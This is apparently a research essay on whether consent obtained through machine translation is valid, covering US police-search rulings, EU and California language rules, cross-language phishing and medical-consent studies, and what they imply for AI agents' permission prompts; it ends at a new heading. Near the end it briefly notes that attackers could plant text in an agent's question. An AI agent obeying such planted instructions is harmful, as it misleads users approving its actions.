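American courts have long had to decide whether consent is valid when the person who gave it may not have understood the request. Many of these cases concern police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but an officer can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents. If a judge later finds that the consent was invalid, prosecutors may be unable to use what the officer found. In several recent cases, the officer asked for permission through a translation app, so the person received the request in words produced by a machine, as users do when an AI agent asks them to confirm an action.

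### "Can I find the car?"

At about three in the morning on September 21, 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration on a Kansas highway. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English and asked whether Wolting spoke Spanish, which he did not. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), Wolting took him to the patrol car and typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered in Spanish or basic English.

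The app worked well enough for Wolting to learn that Cruz-Zamora was from El Paso, was going to see an uncle in Kansas City and was driving his girlfriend's car. Wolting issued a warning about the registration and said "Adios", then asked more questions and learned that there was $7,700 in cash in the car. He typed a request to search it, pointing two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Cruz-Zamora testified that he had not understood that the trooper was asking for permission.

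The translated question on the screen was probably wrong. Wolting remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car". "Search" can mean to look through something or to look for it, but "buscar" normally means to look for it. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask.

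Other questions had also caused confusion. Gardner counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. He once replied, "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating a garbled question about his driving licence.

The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what the app displayed, so the judge could not see the typed question he was answering. In the transcript, Wolting asks whether he understands, and Cruz-Zamora says no. After a sound of typing, he says, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes."

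The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and that the trooper had used no duress or coercion. Judge Carlos Murguia ruled that the government had not proved this. He could not tell whether Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to a search or obeying what he took to be an order. He also refused to treat standing quietly at the roadside during the search as consent, since Cruz-Zamora testified that he did not know he had a choice.

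One piece of evidence for consent was that the driver told the officer not to steal the cash in his car, so he presumably understood that the officer was about to go into it. But he might have said the same thing if he thought he had received an order. The judge mentions the remark but does not discuss it in his reasoning.

### Whose mistake was it?

Prosecutors also argued that they could use the drugs as evidence even if the consent was invalid. Under the good-faith exception, a court can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer acted reasonably, usually by relying on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors said the mistake was Google's, and an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either.

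Murguia rejected this. He accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to find out a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. Wolting had agreed that a live interpreter would be more reliable, although he had not known one was available.

*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a commentary on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, supports this result. The US Supreme Court has excused an officer who relied on a faulty police database of arrest warrants. But police build such databases for checking warrants, and they are usually accurate, whereas everyone knew that Google Translate gave only a rough idea of what someone meant. That argument gets weaker as translation improves. Even with a perfect translator, the missing record would have left the judge unable to confirm what the screen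 displayed.

### Rulings that accepted consent

The Kansas court compared the case with three earlier ones in which judges had accepted consent despite a language barrier. In *United States v. Hernandez* (1995), the driver had answered all the officer's questions sensibly, including those about his job and destination. He agreed to a search of the car when the officer asked in English, and again after reading the request in Spanish.

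In *United States v. Zhang* (2005), an expert testified that the driver, a Mandarin speaker, could not understand even simple questions in English. The judge gave more weight to what the driver did and said. In a recorded phone call from jail, she said the police had wanted to look in the back of the car and she had let them. She thought opening the trunk had been a mistake. Courts rarely have such direct evidence of what someone understood.

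*United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017) looks most like the Kansas case. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, recounts that a Texas trooper asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. The driver opened it, and the trooper searched and found nothing. The trooper then used Google Translate and twice asked "¿Puedo buscar?" The driver said "sí" both times, and the second search turned up methamphetamine. The judge found the Spanish clear enough in context and added that, even if the translation was imprecise, the trooper had relied on it in good faith.

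An appeals court had already accepted almost the same wording as in the Kansas case. In *United States v. Leiva* (2016), an officer asked "¿Puedo buscar su coche?", which experts said meant "May I look for your car?" But the two men were standing near the car, which had not moved since the stop, so the driver could hardly have thought the officer needed to find it. A judge could have reasoned the same way in Kansas, so the mistranslation alone cannot explain why Cruz-Zamora won. His repeated confusion and the missing questions probably mattered more.

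Judge Gruender (2020) relied on *Leiva* in *United States v. Garcia-Garcia*, a federal appeals case about a search at a bus station in Omaha. An investigator used a phone app to ask Adan Garcia-Garcia whether he could search his "bolsa", or bag. Garcia-Garcia said yes, led him outside and gestured towards the passenger area of the bus. The investigator instead pointed to a suitcase beside the bus and asked "¿permite?" Garcia-Garcia raised his hands and nodded, and the investigator found heroin in the suitcase. Garcia-Garcia argued that he had agreed only to a search of his backpack, since "bolsa" does not usually mean a suitcase.

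The court upheld the search, over a dissent. The man had appropriately answered five questions through the app and shown no difficulty with it, and the investigator had earlier used the word "bolsa" while pointing at the man's ticket for the suitcase. Gruender explains that the issue in that court is whether the officer reasonably believed that the person consented, not what the person was thinking.

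That standard protects officers when someone later claims to have been confused in a way nobody could have noticed, but it also means that a person who misunderstands without showing it can give legally valid consent to something they never meant to allow.

### A question that became a statement

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania took a stricter view in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021). Corporal Mark Conrad had stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza for speeding. He spoke English into his phone, and Google Translate displayed the Spanish and read it aloud. The conversation went fairly well, with some strange moments. When Conrad asked for the address she was driving to in New York, the app translated part of her answer, about her truck driver boyfriend, as "my boyfriend is a trailer".

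Conrad then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" According to an FBI linguist, the app's Spanish translation meant something like "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh", and Conrad searched the car and found a large package of fentanyl. She testified that she thought he was talking about checking cars and did not realise he meant to look inside hers.

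Chief Judge Matthew Brann found that she had not consented. If the linguist was right, the app had changed a request into a statement, which is harder to refuse. Brann also declined to assume that the app had translated this sentence correctly because it usually worked: "It need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent." Conrad had not pointed to the car, asked whether she understood, or used a Spanish consent form, which Brann called the apparent "gold standard" when no interpreter is available. A form must still be well translated, and Brann cites a 2002 Tennessee ruling in which the judge found no consent after a form had so many language errors that it made no sense.

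Part of the government's problem was that it did not call the linguist as a witness, so the judge would not assume her translation was accurate. The app had apparently used the verb "registrar", and he had no evidence that this meant "to search". But it is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car, although it can also mean "to register", so the app may have chosen a better word than it did in Kansas. The government lost the point because it had to prove the translation was accurate and offered no proof.

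The court admitted the drugs anyway. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown false identification, which, with other suspicious facts, gave Conrad enough reason to search the car without her consent. An agent that spends a user's money usually has no justification other than the user's consent.

### Decisions since 2025

Courts have recently accepted some such consents and rejected others. In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Judge Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court accepted a driver's nod as consent. A Kentucky trooper had typed questions into Google Translate and shown the Spanish to the driver, who answered in English. The driver's lawyers produced screenshots in which the app translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The court found no evidence of a mistranslation in this case and said the driver had shown none of the confusion that such a question would have caused.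 If the word in the screenshots was "registrar", the translation may have been correct, because "registrar" can also mean "to search".

The court relied on the trooper's testimony that the driver had understood, and Griffin's opinion cites no record of the Spanish text on the phone. The outcome also partly reflects the rules for appeals, which required the judges to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and let them overturn the lower court's findings of fact only for clear error.

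Four months earlier, an Ohio appeals court had rejected consent given in English. In *State v. Arce*, Judge Osowik (2025) recounts that Jeffrey Arce told an officer his English was poor and repeatedly held out his phone so the person on the line could translate. The officer declined each time, then pointed at his car and said, "You're good if we look?" He replied, "Excuse me?" She said, "I said you're okay with us looking in the vehicle." He shrugged and said, "No problem." The search produced cocaine and $18,000 in cash.

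The officer then began reading Arce his rights in English, saw that he did not understand, and called an interpreter. The judges found it inconsistent to argue that he knew enough English to consent to the search but not enough to understand his rights a little later. One of them wrote separately that the case was close and noted that federal courts had accepted similar exchanges. In one, a driver first answered "No, never" to a request to search and then "Yeah, no matter".

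Courts apply a looser standard when the police only have to pass on information. In Iowa, officers must explain certain rights and consequences to a drunk-driving suspect before a breath test. Plu Reh asked for an interpreter in Karenni, his native language, but the police interpreting service had none, so he chose Burmese, which he also spoke. In *State of Iowa v. Plu Reh*, Judge Buller (2026) upheld the use of the breath test because the police had made "reasonable" efforts to convey the information. He noted that no precedent obliged officers to try less reliable methods, such as automated translation or having a friend Reh suggested interpret. A company held to the same standard might satisfy the law by offering a user's second-best language.

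Consent can be valid even when it is not given in a person's first language. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) describes a March 2026 appeal in which judges found that it was not coercive for agents to question a man in English when they knew he was bilingual, and upheld his consent to searches of his phones.

### Which facts made the difference

| Case | How the officer asked | Evidence about understanding | Consent |
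|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez, 1995 | English and written Spanish | Sensible answers throughout | Accepted |
| Zhang, 2005 | English | Her own account in a recorded call | Accepted |
| Leiva, 2016 | Faulty Spanish | The car was close by | Accepted |
| Salas Antuna, 2017 | English with gestures, then Spanish from an app | He opened the trunk | Accepted |
| Cruz-Zamora, 2018 | App | Nine statements that he did not understand | Rejected |
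| Garcia-Garcia, 2020 | App, then simple Spanish | Five fitting answers | Accepted |
| Ramirez-Mendoza, 2021 | App | Garbled exchanges and her testimony | Rejected |
| Arce, 2025 | English with a gesture | Repeated requests for a translator | Rejected |
| Ceja-Torres, 2025 | App | No confusion, according to the trooper | Accepted |

In these cases, judges mostly look for behaviour that would be unlikely if the person had not understood. Opening a trunk or describing a journey is better evidence than saying "yeah". Judges also look for signs that the person is struggling to understand, such as a request for a translator, and expect the officer to respond to them. Neither the use of a translation app nor an inaccurate translation decides the outcome.

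An agent receives much less of this evidence. It cannot see a user shrug or look puzzled when they press "Yes" on a payment screen, and the user normally does nothing comparable to opening a trunk. The agent can still detect some signs of trouble, such as a user asking what a message means or pasting it into a translator, if someone has designed it to look for them.

### The question as the person saw it

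In several cases, it mattered whether there was a record of the question. In Kansas, the government had to prove consent, and the lack of a record counted against it. In Kentucky, it counted against the driver that he could not show the app had mistranslated the question. In a Georgia case described by the Pennsylvania court, *United States v. Mendez-Bernal* (2020), an officer also used a phone app, and the judge accepted the consent partly because a certified translation of the conversation supported it.

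A record of what was typed or said is more reliable than memory. Wolting could not remember whether he had typed "the car" or "your car". The officer in *Arce* testified that she had said, "You don't mind us looking in the vehicle then." On cross-examination she acknowledged her actual words, which sounded more like an instruction.

An AI system should therefore record the question exactly as the person saw or heard it. If an agent writes a payment question in English, shows it in Finnish and stores only the English, its log has the same defect as the evidence in Kansas. A better record would include the displayed text or audio, its language, the sentence it was translated from, and the user's reply. A Finnish speaker could later check whether the question was wrong, although this would not prove that the user understood it.

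It is becoming easier to record both what a person said and how it was translated. KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) reports on an officer in Washington state whose body camera translated a conversation with a driver. A device that films and translates could keep the original speech and the translation together, if its makers choose to store both.

### Duties to translate written information

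Judges in the search cases decide afterwards whether one person understood one question. Other laws require companies to write understandable text in advance, usually for an audience rather than an individual.

The main example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a written request for consent to the use of personal data appears alongside other matters, Article 7 requires the request to be in an "intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The company must also be able to show that the person consented. Article 12 sets a similar standard for explaining what a company does with people's data, especially to children, but neither article specifies which language to use.

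The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, advised in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) that a company should provide a translation when it targets people who speak another language. Running a website in that language or accepting a country's currency can be a sign of targeting. According to Technology Law Dispatch, a legal blog, the final version of the guidelines, from April 2018, says companies should also use what they know about people to judge what those people would probably understand. Months of messages with an assistant provide a great deal of evidence about which languages a person uses.

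The Dutch data protection authority applied the standard to TikTok. Its statement, *TikTok fined for violating children's privacy* (EDPB, 2021), announced a €750,000 fine because TikTok had given its Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement in English. Willkie's *TikTok fined in the Netherlands for GDPR violations* (2021) reports that the violation lasted from May 2018 to July 2020 and that the fine was the maximum under Dutch law for this kind of violation. TikTok filed an objection.

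According to the summary in deceptive.design's *TikTok's ex officio investigation by Dutch DPA*, the authority considered it irrelevant that some Dutch children know English well, because a company cannot assume that all children of that age are equally proficient. The authority did not have to show that any particular child had misunderstood, which makes the rule much easier to enforce than the test in the search cases. But the rule gives less help to individuals outside the expected audience. A Dutch translation would have satisfied the authority without helping a Syrian child in Rotterdam who read only Arabic.

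American contract law generally holds people to what they sign, even if they could not read it, unless the other side misled them. Section 1632 of California's Civil Code makes an exception when a business negotiates mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. For certain contracts, including many consumer loans, car leases and home rentals, the business must provide a full translation in that language before the customer signs. If it does not, the customer can cancel the contract.

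This rule fits an assistant that chats in Vietnamese and then shows an English payment screen. If a car dealer's assistant negotiated a lease in Vietnamese, the dealer would probably owe the customer a Vietnamese contract. But the law covers only five languages and a limited list of contracts, so it would not help someone ordering a shirt. It also exempts a business whose customer negotiated through their own qualified interpreter, and it is unclear how this exemption would apply to a customer who used their own AI agent.

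### Rules for machine translation and AI

A 2024 US regulation requires healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. The regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that dealt with gender identity but left the translation requirement in force.

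Murguia had made a similar distinction between asking a driver's destination and asking to search his car. But the health rule concerns translations, so it may not cover a warning that a model writes directly in Spanish. A translator would have no English original to compare it with, and a hospital might argue that it has not translated anything, though the patient would face much the same risk.

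President Trump's order of March 1, 2025, which made English the official language of the United States, did not repeal these laws. It revoked a 2000 order that directed federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. Agencies may still offer documents and services in other languages, but they now have more freedom to stop. The order does not require private companies to use English, and it cannot override a statute such as the Affordable Care Act.

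The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not specify the language in which ordinary users must be informed. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and this information must be "clear and distinguishable". The Act is more specific about other readers. Companies must translate the formal declaration that a high-risk system meets the rules into a language that national authorities can easily understand. A recital, which explains the law but does not create duties, adds that instructions for high-risk systems should be in a language that the organisations using the systems can easily understand.

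EU lawmakers have set an explicit language rule for users elsewhere, in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they offer their services. Regulators could perhaps interpret "clear" in the AI Act as the Dutch authority interpreted "intelligible", but companies cannot yet be sure they will.

### Permissions given to an AI agent

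These laws cover only some of the permissions a user gives an agent. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a user whose agent bought the wrong thing cannot rely on *Cruz-Zamora*. The GDPR applies if an agent asks whether it may share someone's contacts, but its consent rules do not determine whether a person authorised a £184 payment.

Under the second Payment Services Directive, the closest European rule for payments, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the provider's record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The provider's terms must be in an official language of the country where the service is offered, or in another language that both sides have agreed on. However, the directive does not specify which language an agent must use when it asks a customer to approve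 a payment. The agent could ask in Finnish even if the customer accepted the bank's terms in German years earlier.

It is also unsettled whose understanding would count. If courts asked only whether the user reasonably appeared to consent, given the information the system had, as in *Garcia-Garcia*, a company might be better off not knowing which languages its users read. Under the approach in the TikTok case, the company would have to consider those languages before asking users anything. The TikTok approach protects users better, and it adds little work when the assistant already writes in their language.

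Several companies may also share responsibility for one question, with one supplying the model, another the translation and a third the payment screen. Each could blame another, as the prosecutors in Kansas blamed Google. Murguia held the trooper responsible because he had chosen the tool and used it for an important question. By analogy, the company that accepts the "yes" and acts on it should have to show that it asked a question the user could understand, but none of these laws clearly imposes that duty.

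## How do people act on messages in a language they read poorly?

A duty to ask understandable questions would matter most if people tend to say yes to questions they cannot read. The closest evidence comes from phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a friend, a company or a public body to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away private information. A phishing email resembles a permission request because the reader must decide whether to comply, often quickly and with little information.

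Some earlier research suggested that people are easier to deceive in a language that is not their own. Recent studies disagree, partly because language can affect people's responses in three ways. People may not understand a message, they may ignore it because it is in a foreign language, or they may trust it more because it is in their own language.

### Ignoring English emails

In *Why They Ignore English Emails*, Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) surveyed 862 non-native English speakers (284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese), who role-played how they would handle various emails. Participants were more likely to ignore an email without inspecting it carefully if it was in English than if it was in their native language, especially if they lacked confidence in their English. The Germans and South Koreans generally followed the instructions in native-language emails, also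 without inspecting them carefully.

The journal version of the study, *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (2022), lists five concerns that participants had about recognising phishing in English:

- They had difficulty understanding the content.
- They had difficulty noticing errors and unnatural language.
- They were unfamiliar with phishing emails in English.
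- They paid less attention.
- They had difficulty finding similar cases.

Odd wording is a common sign of fraud, but someone who would notice it at once in Korean may miss it in English, even if they can follow the message.

People do not always behave as they do in a role-play. Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (*Linguistic Hooks*, 2026) later sent simulated phishing emails to the real inboxes of three groups in Kansas: recently resettled African refugees, African students, and US-born students who spoke only English. Every email was in English, had no spelling or grammar mistakes, and appeared to come from the local university. The refugees received 12 emails over two weeks and the students received four over a month.

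| | Refugees | African students | US-born students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 142 | 184 |
| Emails delivered | 228 | 568 | 736 |
| Emails opened | 32.0% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| Emails in which they clicked the link | 1.8% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Emails that led them to give private information | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Clicks as a share of opened emails | 5.5% | 24.8% | 16.7% |

The 19 refugees were among 48 people who had taken part in workshops on using phones safely. Of the 48, 44% spoke no English and 65% said they could not read it well. Most had little schooling, and nearly all reported almost no digital skills. Yet none of the 19 gave anything away, and Menon and colleagues suggest that poor English may have protected them.

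There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The refugees were using new email accounts on an unfamiliar app, and some of the original group lost access to theirs, so some people may have ignored the emails because they rarely checked the inbox. The group was also very small. Even if one refugee in seven would have given something away, a group of 19 would include no such person about one time in twenty. The workshops had also just taught the refugees to be wary of links.

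The refugees were not always cautious. During the workshops, many of them handed the researchers their refugee travel documents, although the researchers had told them to keep private records confidential. The refugees had met the researchers, and interpreters spoke to them in Kiswahili and French. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that phishing in the refugees' own languages might have been more dangerous.

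Some refugees also replied to ten of the emails, often to ask what the message meant, which was safer than clicking or ignoring them. An assistant could use this habit by treating a user's question as a reason to explain itself and wait.

### Fluent readers of a second language

Readers who are fluent in a second language may be at lower risk from phishing than native speakers. In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues surveyed 400 people living in the United States, 100 each with Mandarin, Korean, Spanish or English as their native language. All were fluent in English. Participants looked at simulated emails that were phishing, legitimate or ambiguous. The second-language speakers were less likely to fall for phishing than the native English speakers.

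These people could read the emails, so poor comprehension cannot explain the result. They may have read more attentively because reading English took slightly more effort, or they may have learned to double-check official messages in a country where they did not grow up. People who choose to answer a survey in their second language may also be unusually careful.

The African students in Kansas only partly fit this pattern. They opened fewer than half as many of their emails as the US-born students and gave away slightly less information overall, but they clicked more often once they had opened an email. This does not necessarily mean they were worse judges, because people who open few emails probably open the ones that already look convincing and are then more likely to click. Menon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two student groups.

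### Trusting a message in one's own language

The largest of these experiments tested people who could read both languages well. In *Language as Lure*, Spero, Seow and colleagues (2025) worked with the government of a Melanesian country to send 2,000 of its employees one simulated phishing email a month for four months. Each email was in either English or the local language.

Two of the emails looked like commercial messages, one from a delivery company and one from an airline with special offers. The other two looked like personal requests for help, one with a budget document and the other with a church document. The personal requests drew more clicks in the local language than in English. According to the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025), more than 30% of recipients clicked the link in the local-language church email, more than double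 the rate for the English version.

Many participants said they trusted emails in the local language more because they assumed scammers would not use it. Others believed that the government's email system would block anything dangerous. The University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI 'help scams'* (2025) suggests that the local language may have implied that the sender belonged to the recipient's own group. Spero and colleagues also mention that helping others is important in Melanesian societies, and that emotion may affect people's reasoning less in a foreign language. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that people can be easier to deceive in a language they understand well.

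But people sometimes trust messages in their own language less. The second-language speakers in the American survey described a "weariness" (presumably wariness) of emails in their native language. The review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes a study in Hong Kong in which native Chinese speakers were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after reading about it in English, because they trusted the English information more.

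People may trust the language they expect a genuine sender to use, which would explain all these results. A Korean speaker in Ohio does not expect her bank to write in Korean. A government employee in Melanesia expects a colleague from church to use the local language and a foreign scammer to use English. If this is right, users will probably trust an assistant most when it keeps to the language they normally use with it.

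### Why the phishing studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Hasegawa and Spero and their colleagues compared emails in different languages, while the two American studies compared different groups of people reading English. The readers' abilities also ranged from almost no English to fluency. A fluent second-language reader could be safer than a native speaker when both read English emails, and still be in more danger from an email in her own language than from one in English.

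The studies also differ in what counts as success. Menon and Spero and their colleagues sent only phishing emails, so someone who deleted everything would have had a perfect score, even though the same habit would make them miss genuine messages from a doctor or an employer. Researchers need to include legitimate messages, as Thomsen and colleagues did, to tell good judgement from a habit of ignoring messages.

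### A readable question with an unreadable detail

A person may understand a question and still be unable to check the detail the answer depends on. *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with web links. Participants played an office worker handling 14 emails, three of which were phishing. The phishing links imitated the addresses of well-known services, for example using "paypai" for "paypal".

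Some participants had no help. Others saw the address again after clicking a link and had to confirm that they wanted to continue. A third group first had to do a short task, such as retyping the site's name or picking it from a list, and saw a warning if their answer did not match the real destination. The researchers ran the study in the United States, then repeated it with 300 people in Germany and 300 in Japan. Native speakers translated everything except the web addresses.

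| Phishing emails that succeeded | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.5% | 53.2% | 82.2% |
| Asked to confirm | 57.2% | 38.4% | 60.7% |
| Inspection task | 35.0% | 25.9% | 57.1% |

A simple confirmation helped in all three countries, but more than half of the phishing emails still succeeded in the United States and Japan. The tasks worked much better than a confirmation for Americans and Germans, but barely better for the Japanese.

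When participants had to retype a misspelled address, the trick still worked 8% of the time in Germany, 17% in the United States and 41% in Japan. Poor English alone is unlikely to explain Japan's higher rate, since the Germans were not native speakers either and did better than the Americans. But Germans grow up with the Latin alphabet, while the Japanese participants had to check names in a script that was not their own.

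The Japanese participants were also older and used technology less, so the script may not be the whole reason. Lain and colleagues suspect that some of them followed the instructions too faithfully. When the list contained both the real company's address and the fake one, they may have correctly picked the fake one as the link's destination and then continued to it, without realising that the task was a warning.

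Permission requests contain details of the same kind. An assistant could ask in perfect Japanese for permission to pay a company whose name is in Latin letters, and the user might miss one wrong letter in the name. Translating the request would not help, because the company's name has to stay as it is.

### What patients understand when they consent

Phishing studies record what people do but seldom what they understood. Medical researchers have measured understanding more directly, because doctors need informed consent before an operation or a risky treatment.

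*Prohibiting Babel* (Gerger, Graf and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 patients at Vienna's General Hospital who were due to have a general anaesthetic. A doctor explained the anaesthetic to each patient by telephone. Thirty patients spoke German well. The researchers randomly assigned the other 60 to a professional interpreter or to a lay one, such as a relative or friend. Immediately afterwards, a researcher asked all the patients what they remembered, using professional interpreters for both groups that had needed interpreting.

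In each group, at least 97% of patients said they had understood. But the share who could recall a given fact ranged from 27% to 67% among patients with lay interpreters, compared with 73% to 100% among German speakers and patients with professional interpreters. When asked about eating before the anaesthetic, which can be dangerous, only 11 of the 30 patients with lay interpreters remembered the answer, compared with 26 of those with professional interpreters and 27 of the German speakers.

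Some of this difference may have arisen before the interpreter said anything. Of the patients with lay interpreters, 30% said the doctor had not explained possible side effects, compared with 3% in each of the other groups. The doctors knew which kind of interpreter each patient had, and nobody recorded the calls. The interpreters may have left things out, or the doctors may have said less when the conversation was difficult. The patients thought they had understood, probably because they had no way of knowing what they had missed.

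The Vienna result weakens studies that rely on patients' own reports of understanding. In a hospital survey, *Impact of language concordant care on comprehension and adherence*, 97% of patients who preferred English said they had understood the instructions for preventing infection, as did 93% of those who preferred another language, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the patients in Vienna gave similar answers even though many could not recall the basic facts.

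A professional interpreter does not always solve the problem. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, staged consultations about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, with volunteers in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or the related language Sylheti. Each volunteer spoke with a doctor through a professional interpreter and received, at random, a consent form either in English only or in both English and Bengali.

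The researchers then checked whether the volunteers understood that the treatment would not cure the disease but was meant to prolong and improve life. With the bilingual form, 27 of 45 volunteers (60.0%) understood this, compared with 16 of 46 (34.8%) with the English form. The volunteers with the bilingual form were also more confident that they had understood. Having a written form in a language they could read apparently helped them beyond what a good interpreter had provided.

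Still, 40% of the volunteers with the bilingual form misunderstood the purpose of the treatment. A week or two earlier, only 19 of 121 had understood it from a Bengali booklet designed to be easy to read. The study had no comparison group of English speakers, so some of the difficulty may have come from the subject itself. The volunteers were healthy and were imagining that a friend or relative was ill. Real patients might listen harder or be too upset to take much in.

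Seeing the interpreter may help too. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* includes a randomised trial in an American children's emergency department. Among parents with limited English, 74.6% of those who had an interpreter by video could name their child's diagnosis, compared with 59.8% of those who had one by telephone. Both groups rated the quality of the interpreting about the same. A voice assistant is more like the telephone, which is another reason to show an important question on a screen as well.

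In practice, many patients get less help than the volunteers in these studies. *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes* describes a review of patient records from 2004 to 2006 at a public hospital in San Francisco. Only 41% of patients with limited English had a consent form in their own language or one that an interpreter had signed. The records are old, and they show what the hospital documented, not what patients understood.

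### Do people decide differently in a foreign language?

Even someone who fully understands a question may answer it differently in a foreign language. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect, and first found it with problems that describe the same facts in different words. People tend to prefer a safe option when they read that 70% of patients will survive, and to gamble when they read that 30% will die. In several experiments, this inconsistency shrank or disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language they knew well. The usual explanation is that words in a foreign language provoke weaker emotions.

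Reading in a foreign language can improve some decisions, but it could also weaken a warning. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which Italian speakers judged hazards such as nuclear power to be less risky when they read about them in English. Chinese speakers judged diseases and the side effects of treatments to be less serious in English than in Chinese. An English warning about mixing two medicines might therefore worry a Chinese speaker less than it should, even if she understands every word.

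Reading in a foreign language probably has only a small effect on people's decisions. The best-studied cases are moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), a meta-analysis of many such studies, confirmed that people are more willing to sacrifice the stranger when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, and found that those who know the language better are less likely to do so. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later discussion of this research, describes the combined effect as very small and limited to dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim.

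Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, Dias Costa (2026) argues that people using a foreign language find it harder to explain why an act is wrong, so they fall back on counting lives, which is easier to express. On this view, the foreign language does not make them reason better.

The foreign language effect may not occur at all in decisions about money. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, found none in gambles with real payoffs and chances described in words. Other studies have generally found little or no effect when a problem is emotionally neutral or mostly about numbers, and a request to pay £184 to the electricity company is both. For most permission requests, failing to understand the question is therefore a much bigger danger than understanding it but feeling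 less strongly about it.

### From emails to permission requests

The three effects lead to different predictions about how a user will answer an agent. Suppose a user receives 100 harmless requests, such as paying the correct electricity bill, and 100 harmful ones, such as paying the same sum to a stranger. The numbers below are invented.

| What the user does | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved |
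|---|---|---|
| Reads and understands each question | 95 | 20 |
| Does not understand, and usually presses "Yes" to get on | 80 | 80 |
| Ignores most questions in a foreign language | 5 | 5 |
| Understands, but trusts questions in their own language too much | 98 | 40 |

A user who does not understand the questions approves harmful and legitimate requests equally often, because nothing in the text can affect the answer. The confirmation therefore stops a harmful request only if the user happens to say no. A user who ignores the questions is safe from a stranger's request, but also leaves the electricity bill unpaid. A user who trusts their own language too much can still tell the two kinds of request apart, but approves more harmful ones than they otherwise would.

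Translating a question into the user's own language helps them understand it, but may also make them less suspicious of it. The benefit probably far outweighs the risk when the user could not read the original at all. For someone who reads both languages well, like the employees in Melanesia, translation adds little understanding and might add some misplaced trust. An attacker who can plant text in an agent's question would presumably write it in the user's own language.

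None of the studies above tested people using an AI assistant, which is a very different situation from receiving an email. An email from a stranger interrupts people, and they can usually ignore it without consequence, whereas an agent's question comes during a task they started and want to finish. People who would delete an English email may therefore press "Yes" to an English question, so the protection that Menon and colleagues saw among the refugees could easily disappear.

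Users may also trust an assistant more than an inbox. Some employees in Melanesia relied on their email system to block anything dangerous, and users may similarly assume that an assistant has already checked whatever it asks them to approve. Most requests are harmless, which encourages users to approve them by habit. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts.

A user can ask an assistant what its question means, which is much safer than asking the sender of a suspicious email to explain it. This works only if the assistant answers in a language the user reads and has not followed instructions planted by an attacker.

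Researchers could test these predictions by having people with different language skills use an agent for a real task, such as booking a trip within a budget. They would randomise the language of each permission request and include a few harmful requests, with safeguards so that nobody lost money. Counting how many harmful and harmless requests people approved would show whether those who ignore emails they cannot read also ignore requests that are holding up their own booking.

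## How often do models write in a language the user did not choose?

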